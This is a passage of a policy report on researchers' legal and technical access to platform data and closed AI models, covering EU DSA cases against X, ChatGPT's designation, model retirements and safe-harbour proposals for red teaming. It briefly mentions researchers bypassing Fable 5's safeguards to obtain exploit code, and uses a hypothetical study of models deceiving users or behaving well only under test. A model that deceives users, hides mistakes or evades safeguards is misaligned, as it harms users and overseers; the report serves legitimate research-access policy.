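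X replied that scrapers can send its servers millions or even billions of requests, encourage fake accounts and deprive it of API sales. It also had serious legal arguments. Article 40(12) does not mention scraping, whereas EU lawmakers wrote an explicit exception, with conditions, when they wanted to permit automated copying for research under copyright law. X also cited a 2015 judgment of the EU's highest court, in a dispute involving the airline Ryanair, to show that a website may restrict scraping by contract.

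The Commission relied partly on recital 98, an introductory passage of the DSA, which states that services "should not prevent" eligible researchers from using publicly accessible data. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself, so this finding may be the Commission's most vulnerable on data access. However, the Ryanair judgment predates the DSA, and a later law can limit what a contract may forbid.

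The Commission currently holds that a contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers do not need to ask X first, because waiting for permission could cause undue delay, but they must still meet all five conditions and comply with data protection law. Marsh and Seiling warn that X can detect scrapers and may block them, and that a blocked researcher would have to prove their eligibility to get the block lifted. A cautious team may therefore still prefer to ask X first.

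### The fine and the action plan

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, including €40 million for restricting data access. The rest was for misleading users with paid blue check marks and for an inadequate public archive of advertisements.

X also had to propose remedies, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, review applications faster and better, and change its terms to no longer forbid these researchers from scraping public data. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. If X meets this deadline, researchers will get access more than three years after it was due in August 2023. That is too late for some studies, because posts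 containing hate speech or disinformation often disappear within weeks.

In its opinion of 15 June, the national regulators' board called the changes partly adequate but considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, explain that X's promise on scraping may have little effect, because X will stop forbidding scraping by contract but has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means. Its promise of "appropriate volumes" of data is also vague, and the DSA does not define "publicly accessible".

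A company can also approve every applicant and still withhold important data. Bekavac and Palmieri report that Instagram sends a user's browser 236 items of data about a single post, but researchers can get only 100 of them through Meta's API. TikTok's research API provides 32 of 186. The missing items include labels showing whether the platform has moderated a post or made it less prominent. Researchers can therefore study how users behave much more easily than how the platform treats their posts. Content can take up to four days to reach these APIs, so researchers never receive Instagram Stories, which vanish after 24 hours.

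X's auditor could test for such gaps by comparing the API's results with what users see. An auditor who only confirmed that a form and a free plan exist would miss them. X's record is not encouraging. The company changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA risk audits, according to Bekavac and Palmieri.

It is also unclear whether X will admit more people. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. It contains no case in which X granted direct access. The tracker depends on volunteers, so it may miss successes, and X had approved 12 people by May 2024. Still, Samuel sensibly advises researchers to apply under the new procedure and record what happens.

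### Democracy Reporting International v. X

Researchers can go to court without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation that studies online debate around elections, has sued X twice. The fullest account is *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the winning side, DRI and the legal charity that supported it.

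DRI lost the first case, which concerned data on German elections, because the court decided that DRI had waited too long to request an urgent order. German courts grant these orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two of learning about the problem. The court did accept that a German court could hear the claim, which X had disputed because its European company is registered in Ireland.

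For its next project, on the Hungarian election of spring 2026, DRI gave X strict deadlines and went to court as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same Berlin court ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give DRI API access until 30 June, without a quota.

The Berlin court's ruling on where DRI could sue may matter most. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based, but they make an exception for tort, a wrongful act that harms someone. The court treated the refusal of data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Germany. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues consider lawsuits in Ireland too expensive for most research projects.

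The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without the Commission. X had argued that only individuals can be researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments. DRI had requested public posts from roughly three months before the election to three months after it. The court found this request proportionate and DRI's data protection plan adequate.

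The judgment is encouraging for researchers, but its reach is limited. It came from urgent proceedings, other German courts need not follow it, and election research is an unusually easy case because the systemic risk and the deadline are both obvious. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

### The appeal and the charge of censorship

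X and Musk have separately asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, and both cases are pending. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join them on X's side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), this is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the court.

The department objects to how the Commission identified the "provider" of X. The Commission addressed its decision to several companies and to Musk personally. The department argues that this ignores the legal separation between companies and their owners and extends EU power to American businesses with no connection to the service. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called the Commission's case solid and said the Commission had "a lot of evidence".

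The US objection concerns who is liable and where EU law applies, not what researchers are entitled to. X could therefore win on that point and still owe researchers access. A ruling on Article 40(12) itself would affect every platform. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to take part so that the court hears from researchers too.

When House Republicans published the decision, they called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision", and in a later report they described the data at issue as "coveted" back-end data. Marsh and Seiling reply that X's users can already see this data and that X sells it. They add that the decision was never going to remain secret, because the Commission must publish a version of it after considering the rights of those named in the decision.

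The reply is convincing on data access. Article 40(12) does not require X to delete or hide any post, and researchers could use the data to find out whether platforms remove too much. The charge is stronger against other parts of the DSA. Services must reduce risks to "civic discourse", a vague term, and a company that fears a large fine might remove lawful posts to be safe. Research on disinformation could add to that pressure, but the problem would then be how platforms and regulators respond to findings, which is a weak reason to prevent the research.

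The dispute has already affected individual researchers. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, some linked to DRI. US sanctions also target some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA.

### Meta and TikTok

Besides X, the Commission has opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu over suspected breaches of Article 40(12). On 24 October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

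More than a year later, the finding against Meta remains open. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these only make it easier to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that they did not resolve the question of researchers' access. TikTok's December 2025 settlement concerned advertising transparency, so it did not resolve the data-access finding either.

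In X's case, the Commission took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. If Meta and TikTok settle instead, researchers may get improvements sooner, but the Commission won't issue a reasoned decision like the one against X, from which other platforms could learn what the law requires.

### Contracts, filters and retirement dates

Article 40(12) suits posts better than AI models, because X only has to supply copies of existing posts, while a developer would have to keep running the model. Even so, a developer that sells API access to any business would struggle to argue that the same access is too dangerous for a university team. X similarly struggled to explain why data it sold for $5,000 a month was too sensitive for researchers. This comparison supports only requests for access the developer already sells, so it would not help a team that wants to test the model without its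 safeguards.

A right to test a model would also have to cover technical barriers. Suppose a developer deleted the clause in its terms that forbids the invented team's deception test. The team would be safer from a lawsuit, but the developer's automatic filters might still block its prompts or suspend its account, leaving it with no replies to study.

DRI won an urgent order partly because the election date was fixed. A model's announced retirement date could show urgency in the same way, if researchers had a legal right to use the model. But 60 days is very little time to apply, be refused, sue and appeal. The order against X was also probably easy to obey, since X already ran the API. An order to keep an old model running would burden a developer much more.

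## The EU right to non-public data and its extension to ChatGPT

Researchers who get X's public posts still cannot see which users X showed those posts to, or what the company learned from its own experiments. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, they can ask a Digital Services Coordinator to make the company supply this non-public data. Nobody seems to have obtained any data this way yet. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the same rules, making it the first chatbot they cover.

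### From application to data

The DSA left most of the procedure to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), usually called the delegated act. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

Each very large service must publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who found the catalogues superficial so far. Applicants therefore have to guess what a company records when they decide what to request.

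Researchers then apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. For most large services, the second is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply at home first, because the regulator expects many applications. The home coordinator gives only an initial assessment, and the Irish regulator makes the decision.

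Applicants must meet the five conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves them, they become vetted researchers for that one project. The coordinator then sends the company a reasoned request that specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the conditions. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal, so later applicants can see what succeeded.

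The company can ask the coordinator to amend the request on two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data. The coordinator then checks whether the data does not exist or whether the company cannot read it, for example because it is encrypted. The second is that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information, such as trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. A company's commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The coordinator may consult independent experts, which could be useful if an AI developer claims that a request would expose weaknesses in its model.

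If the company disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The law firm Matheson writes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company may need to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law if it thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
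|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | coordinator | 80 working days, extendable |
| Request for amendment | company | 15 days |
| Decision on the amendment | coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | company | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start | company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediation | company, coordinator and mediator | 40 working days |

If every stage took the full time, the process would last nearly eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. That is longer than the six months' notice OpenAI promises before it retires a generally available model, and much longer than Anthropic's 60 days.

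The coordinator also decides how researchers will receive the data, and may let them download it or require them to work in a clean room run by the company or someone else. The clean room's operator must provide enough computing power for the project. Unless the reasoned request explicitly allows it, the company cannot make researchers delete data or restrict their use of standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research. Researchers had complained about both restrictions in Meta's clean room.

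The company must also provide any documentation researchers need to understand the data, including changelogs. The academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020 would have benefited from a dated list of the emergency measures that changed their comparison group.

### A rejected request for TikTok data

Goanta and Iamnitchi candidly describe a failed application in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok had apparently given some candidates an unfair advantage.

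The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably return, such as those with particular hashtags or from particular accounts. It also asked for non-public data: records of how people shared posts outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The researchers applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator notified them of its rejection on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. It found that they had not adequately shown five things:

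1. that they qualified as vetted researchers, which includes belonging to a research organisation
2. that they were independent of commercial interests
3. that they could keep the data secure and confidential
4. that they needed this data for this period
5. what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The regulator apparently accepted that the researchers met only two of the seven conditions, disclosing their funding and having the purpose of studying a systemic risk. The problem was mainly the evidence they supplied. For example, they worked full time at universities but could not prove it because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. TikTok did not get to object, because the application never reached the stage of a reasoned request.

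Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had wrongly treated the application like one for a research grant. A company can challenge the regulator's decision in court, so the application needs to meet a legal standard of proof. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities applying together may also need a contract that settles who is liable if someone leaks the data.

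The team also thinks it applied too early. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the regulator published its guidance on 20 February, one day after the rejection. The team had applied partly to test the new system, so its rejection is weak evidence of how better-prepared applicants will fare. But two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and many other applicants will know less.

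Even if an application succeeds, the research results could be hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that researchers will not be allowed to share the data outside their team, even with a journal's peer reviewers. Since approval covers only one project, a second team would presumably need its own approval to reanalyse the data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi nevertheless defend strict safeguards. Researchers may request records of what individuals saw and did, and the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an academic's personality quiz. A regulator that approved a careless team could cause similar harm and discredit the procedure.

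### Forty-nine applications and no known approval

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most requested social media data, and the main subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official had said no researcher had obtained access, although regulators were getting closer to granting it.

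In her talk on 16 September, Weller said that the coordinators had still not approved any applications. The 80 working days that began on 19 May ended around 10 September, so by then all 49 applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay. No report of an approval seems to have appeared since.

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, in the first week of the new rules. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) states that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this research, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook the request for an approval. If AlgorithmWatch does get the data, its case will be the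 closest precedent for research on ChatGPT.

Although the procedure is new, the lack of approvals is discouraging. Even X had admitted 12 people after eight months, though to much less sensitive data. Some applications may be close to approval, since Weller described several rounds of questions between coordinators and researchers. Regulators also had to write guidance while assessing the first applications. The next group of applicants should have a better chance, particularly if an application succeeds and its summary appears on the portal.

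### Why the Commission calls ChatGPT a search engine

The DSA became law two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has no category for chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, over three times the threshold for this designation (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

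The Commission publicly explained its reasoning in a single paragraph, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites.

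In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which is part of a social network. The Commission said in October 2025 that the DSA could cover large AI models built into a service it had already designated. Researchers might therefore be able to request data about Grok on X and AI Overviews on Google Search. Claude has no designation of its own, so researchers have no comparable right to data about it unless it is built into a designated service.

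OpenAI has four months from notification of the designation to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess systemic risks every year. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that it must also do so before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which could be often because ChatGPT's models change so frequently. These assessments will help researchers because OpenAI's data catalogue should include data on the risks it identifies. The Irish regulator will decide on requests for OpenAI's non-public data, as it did for TikTok.

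### Does the designation cover the API and retired models?

No regulator or court has yet decided what researchers may request from OpenAI, so any answer is an inference from the wording of the law and from cases about other services.

The Commission designated ChatGPT, not every product that uses OpenAI's models, and how much of ChatGPT the designation covers is uncertain. Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* discussed whether the law would treat the search function as a separate service or as part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They also argue that if the designation covers only search, ordinary chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

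The Commission excluded private messages when it designated Facebook, and OpenAI might cite that exclusion to keep ChatGPT conversations out too. The comparison is weak because private messages pass between users, whereas OpenAI's own model writes the replies in ChatGPT, so the risks of those replies come from the service itself.

The developer API probably falls outside the designation, because it is a separate product that businesses build into their own software. The invented team could not use Article 40 to demand cheaper API access or an exemption from the API's terms. But it might be able to request records about a model that runs in both the API and ChatGPT, as long as it is studying a risk arising from ChatGPT.

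Retired models are an even less promising case. Article 40(4) concerns data that a company holds, but the invented team wants OpenAI to run a model. The team could argue that a retired model's weights are data, since they are numbers in a file. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and that companies prefer a narrow reading limited to predefined, anonymised and aggregated datasets. A regulator could in theory let researchers run the old model in a clean room with enough computing power, but OpenAI would object, citing security and trade secrets, and a regulator that has yet to approve its first request is unlikely to begin with model weights.

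Researchers have a better claim to existing records about a retired model, such as test results, but the delegated act does not require companies to keep data in case someone applies for it. If OpenAI had already deleted the records, it could ask for an amendment on the ground that it no longer had them.

### Private conversations and public data

Article 40(12) will also apply to ChatGPT, so eligible researchers will be able to request data that is publicly accessible on the service. On a social network, such data is mainly posts. Most ChatGPT conversations are visible only to the user and OpenAI, so they do not qualify, though conversations that users have published through a link might.

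ChatGPT's replies to a researcher's own prompts are a harder case. In Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), Daphne Keller argues that “publicly accessible” should cover information a platform shows to the public. She thinks a login requirement should not automatically make that information private if anyone can get an account. By extension, a reply that anyone could obtain might count as public, even though ChatGPT shows it only after a prompt. A conventional search engine also shows its results only after someone enters a query.

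If regulators accepted this reading, researchers could gain a right to automated testing. The hypothetical team could then rely on the Commission's finding on scraping in the X case to run its 500 prompts through ChatGPT with a script, even if OpenAI's terms prohibited automated use.

OpenAI could reasonably object that a search engine mostly points to existing pages, while ChatGPT writes a new reply at some cost each time, so the researchers would be demanding a service and not just data. No court has considered either argument.

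Even if the researchers won, they would be testing ChatGPT as the public sees it, with its hidden instructions and filters, and could not insist on an unchanged snapshot. That would suit a study of what happens to ordinary users but be much less useful for finding out whether the deception came from the model or from the instructions around it.

### Logs, changelogs and internal tests

The delegated act gives examples of non-public data that researchers may request. They were evidently written with social media and online shops in mind, but several have plausible equivalents at an AI developer. The second and third columns of the table are inferences.

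| Example in the delegated act | Possible equivalent for ChatGPT | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Changelogs of content moderation systems | Dates and descriptions of changes to models, system prompts and filters | Details could help people evade filters |
| Results of tests on new features before release | Internal safety tests of a new model | Trade secrets and security |
| What individual users saw and how they interacted with it | Conversation logs | Privacy |

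A changelog would be the most sensible first request, because it contains little or no personal data and would help researchers identify silent updates. Researchers could often use it to find the cause of a shift that Chauvin and colleagues' methods had detected. OpenAI could give the date of each change without disclosing the details of its filters.

The hypothetical team could learn more from internal tests, including whether OpenAI had seen the same deception before release and whether an earlier version of the model behaved differently. But a company that expects outsiders to read its test results may run fewer tests or describe them less frankly. A regulator could reduce this risk by limiting the request to completed tests on released models.

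Conversation logs are the most sensitive of the three, since people tell ChatGPT about their health, work and relationships. They are also the only direct record of how often the model deceives real users. A regulator might let the team run a program over the logs in a clean room and export only the totals, so that nobody outside OpenAI would need to read most of the conversations. The team would still have to check a sample by hand to test whether the program could recognise deception.

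Any such request must concern a systemic risk in the EU or the measures a company takes against it. As with public data, the researchers can work anywhere, according to Germany's Weizenbaum Institute. But the Irish regulator might need extra time to check the transfer of personal data to a team in Toronto.

This condition would exclude some research on misaligned behaviour. Besides the risks already mentioned, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists harm to public security, mental well-being and consumer protection. A study of whether ChatGPT encourages users' delusions would easily meet the condition. The invented team's study of a bookkeeping assistant would meet it only if the team could link the study to something like consumer protection. The team would do better to study whether ChatGPT hides its mistakes from people who ask about medicines. Researchers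 studying whether a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test might cite public security, but they would have to explain how such behaviour in ChatGPT could harm people in the EU.

The Commission's broad reading of "solely" in the X case suggests that a team could request data on general deception to explain ChatGPT's false medical advice. The Irish regulator would still have to agree that the team needed all of that data.

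If the team applied in mid-January 2027, the regulator's answer would be due in May. OpenAI might have replaced the model by then, though the team could still analyse any records OpenAI had kept.

### A second route under discussion in Britain

British researchers can use the EU procedure only to study risks in the EU. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, published a report proposing ways to improve access in Britain. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises three recommendations: clearer guidance on scraping public data for research, common standards for people who want to donate their own data, and a new independent intermediary.

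The taskforce wants Parliament to establish the intermediary by law. It would approve researchers, help manage the data and arrange secure access, giving researchers and platforms a single body to deal with. It could spare universities much of the separate legal and security work that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe, but it could also create another long wait if the government gave it too few staff.

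Meta has agreed to time limits and other protections for American teenagers in a proposed legal settlement, and the British government expects similar protections for users in Britain. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, argues for reform because independent researchers need data to find out whether such measures work. Developers and governments will have the same difficulty assessing chatbot safeguards if only the developer can measure their effects.

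The recommendations are not law, and they concern social media. But data donation could work for ChatGPT without new legislation, because users can already download their conversation histories. Suppose 1,000 people donated theirs and the invented team found that ChatGPT had hidden a mistake from 30 of them. The team would have real examples of deception without asking OpenAI for its logs. It could not treat 3% as the rate among all users, because donors might be unusual or leave out embarrassing conversations. It also would not see the hidden instructions behind each reply. But it could ask consenting donors what happened after they believed the model.

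## Lost access to closed AI models and the protections proposed

A right to data does not help researchers who need a model that its developer has switched off. Developers retire models regularly, but in two cases researchers had almost no warning. OpenAI discontinued its Codex models in March 2023 with three days' notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models the same day the US government ordered it to.

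### Codex, March 2023

Codex was a group of OpenAI models that wrote code. (OpenAI has since reused the name for other products.) From 2021 researchers could use it free through OpenAI's API in a limited beta. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that the service would end three days later. Its email, which a user copied into the forum discussion *Who is still using Codex?*, encouraged everyone to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the grounds that the newer models had become good at coding.

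In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report finding 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They consider this an undercount because it leaves out work published elsewhere and papers still in progress. However, some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without running it, so the count doesn't fully support their statement that hundreds of papers would become irreproducible.

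Switching to GPT-3.5 would not have let researchers reproduce the results of papers that used Codex, because it was a different model. Kapoor and Narayanan note that it was also worse than Codex in some settings.

OpenAI's spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been a free, limited beta with tight usage limits from the start, separate from the company's widely available models. That is a fair answer to a business that had built a product on a trial version, but it does little for researchers, who lost access to the model used in their finished papers however clearly OpenAI had labelled it a beta.

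After the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will continue to support it for researchers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). This only partly reversed the shutdown. Researchers had to apply, OpenAI did not explain how it would choose among them, and it promised access only for an unspecified "limited period". OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives both 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024 as shutdown dates for the model code-davinci-002. The list gives no reason for the second date, which probably marks the end of researchers' access. If so, the protests gained researchers about nine months.

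OpenAI's rules have improved since then. In 2023 it kept dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months. On 11 June 2026 it gave six months' notice that it would withdraw the first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December. But a free beta like Codex would probably count as a preview model today, and OpenAI could still withdraw it with about two weeks' notice.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

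Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale, resumed for a set of approved American organisations.

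The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can judge only one side's evidence.

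Few finished studies can have depended on models that had been public for three days, so this withdrawal destroyed much less research than the end of Codex. It had a longer-lasting effect on the service, because Anthropic added a new classifier before restoring Fable 5. The classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of danger, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that the safeguards stop, and Anthropic notifies the user.

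Suppose the invented team had run its 500 prompts on 10 June and found 60 deceptive replies, a rate of 12%. It repeats the test in July, and the classifier sends 100 of the prompts to Opus 4.8, which answers all of them honestly. If Fable 5 still gives deceptive replies to 12% of the other 400, the team will count 48 and might conclude that the rate had fallen to 9.6%. The notices would let it separate the two models' replies. It should compare the 400 prompts only with the same 400 from June, because the classifier does not pick requests at random.

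*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that Fable 5 had become worse after its return and that it refused basic biology questions. These complaints were not measurements, although Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8.

Governments may restrict models again. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Deutsche Welle reported (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By early August the administration had reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from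 sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

A promise from Anthropic to its researchers would not have helped in June, because Anthropic already wanted to keep the models available. Only an exemption in the government's order could have protected the researchers. The episode also gives outside testers a reason to hesitate before reporting a weakness in a model, since a report may now lead to everyone, including them, losing access to it.

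### The safe harbour that Facebook refused

The best-known proposal for protecting AI researchers began as a proposal about Facebook. In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, writing on behalf of five journalists and researchers including Narayanan, asked the company to create a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or lawsuits when they follow stated rules.

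Facebook's terms prohibited scraping and temporary research accounts, which a journalist might set up to see what Facebook recommends to a new user with particular interests. Anyone who used either method risked losing their real account or being sued for breach of contract. The Knight First Amendment Institute also warned of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that Facebook, federal prosecutors and some courts had applied to people who broke a website's terms.

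The Knight Institute wanted Facebook to permit collecting user data and using fake accounts for research in the public interest. Techdirt's *Facebook Asked To Change Terms Of Service To Protect Journalists* (2018) quotes part of the Institute's letter, including conditions on how researchers could use, sell and disclose the data. The conditions mattered because both methods had been misused. CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook’s rules?* (2018) noted that harvested user data had caused the Cambridge Analytica scandal and that a Russian "troll farm" had used fake accounts to spread propaganda.

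More than 200 researchers supported the proposal in an open letter in June 2019. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook conceded that its terms "sometimes get in the way" of such work but said researchers could get the data they needed through other channels. Facebook rejected the proposal after further talks.

In October 2020 Facebook demanded that Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University stop using their tool for studying political advertisements. It closed their accounts on 3 August 2021. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020), a page the institute later updated, adds that Edelson had told Facebook hours earlier that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the attack on the Capitol. The timing alone does not establish why Facebook acted that day, since the dispute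 over the tool was already ten months old, though it looks bad for the company. Whatever its reason, Facebook could end research into its own platform by closing two accounts.

### Legal and technical protection for AI researchers

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, adapted the idea in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They argue that AI developers have even more control over outside research than social media companies do. Anyone can see many social media posts, but researchers need an account to use a leading AI model, and its replies to them are not public.

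They ask developers for two commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because a developer that promised not to sue the invented team could still stop its study by closing its account, and keeping the account open would not protect the team from a lawsuit.

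A developer also has to distinguish researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or non-profits could approve accounts in advance, or that the developer could explain each suspension and offer a proper appeal. Advance approval would avoid interruptions but might exclude freelancers and people at little-known institutions. Anyone can appeal, but only after their research has been stopped. A slow appeal could also use up most of a 60-day notice of a model's retirement.

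In 2022, the US Justice Department issued a narrower policy, which recommends against charging people for good-faith security research. It does not prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it concerns security flaws. A team that tests whether a bookkeeping assistant lies to a manager might struggle to argue that such lying is a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore extend the definition of good-faith research to include research on any unwanted behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids people to provoke.

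The paper's evidence that researchers avoid risky work comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. It describes researchers who test harmless text prompts when more dangerous ones matter more, or who share findings only with close contacts. This evidence is plausible and matches what researchers told the European Commission about X, but it cannot show how many studies were never done. The paper also mentions that developers suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

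A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't keep a model available. Longpre and colleagues list "continual access to a static model" among researchers' needs, but neither of the two commitments they propose would have kept Codex running.

### Access to more than a model's replies

A few months earlier, Bucknall and Trager had addressed access to the model itself in *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023). Structured access means letting outsiders use a system through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Developers already do this when they sell access through an API. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what else researchers needed, and proposed a research API. It would keep stable versions of models available after newer ones appear, provide more information about each model, and let researchers examine or modify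 models in ways ordinary customers cannot.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) goes further and argues that auditors need white-box access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send prompts and read replies, while white-box access also lets them examine the weights and the calculations that produce each reply. The paper also calls for auditors to have documents such as descriptions of the training data and the results of internal tests.

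The table applies these kinds of access to the invented team's study of deception.

| Access | What the team could find out |
|---|---|
| Replies only | How often the model deceives a manager in the team's prompts |
| Probabilities of possible next words | Whether an honest reply was nearly a deceptive one |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | How easily a little training makes the model more deceptive |
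| Earlier versions from the same training | When the deception first appeared |
| Weights and internal calculations | Whether the model processes a lie differently from an honest mistake |

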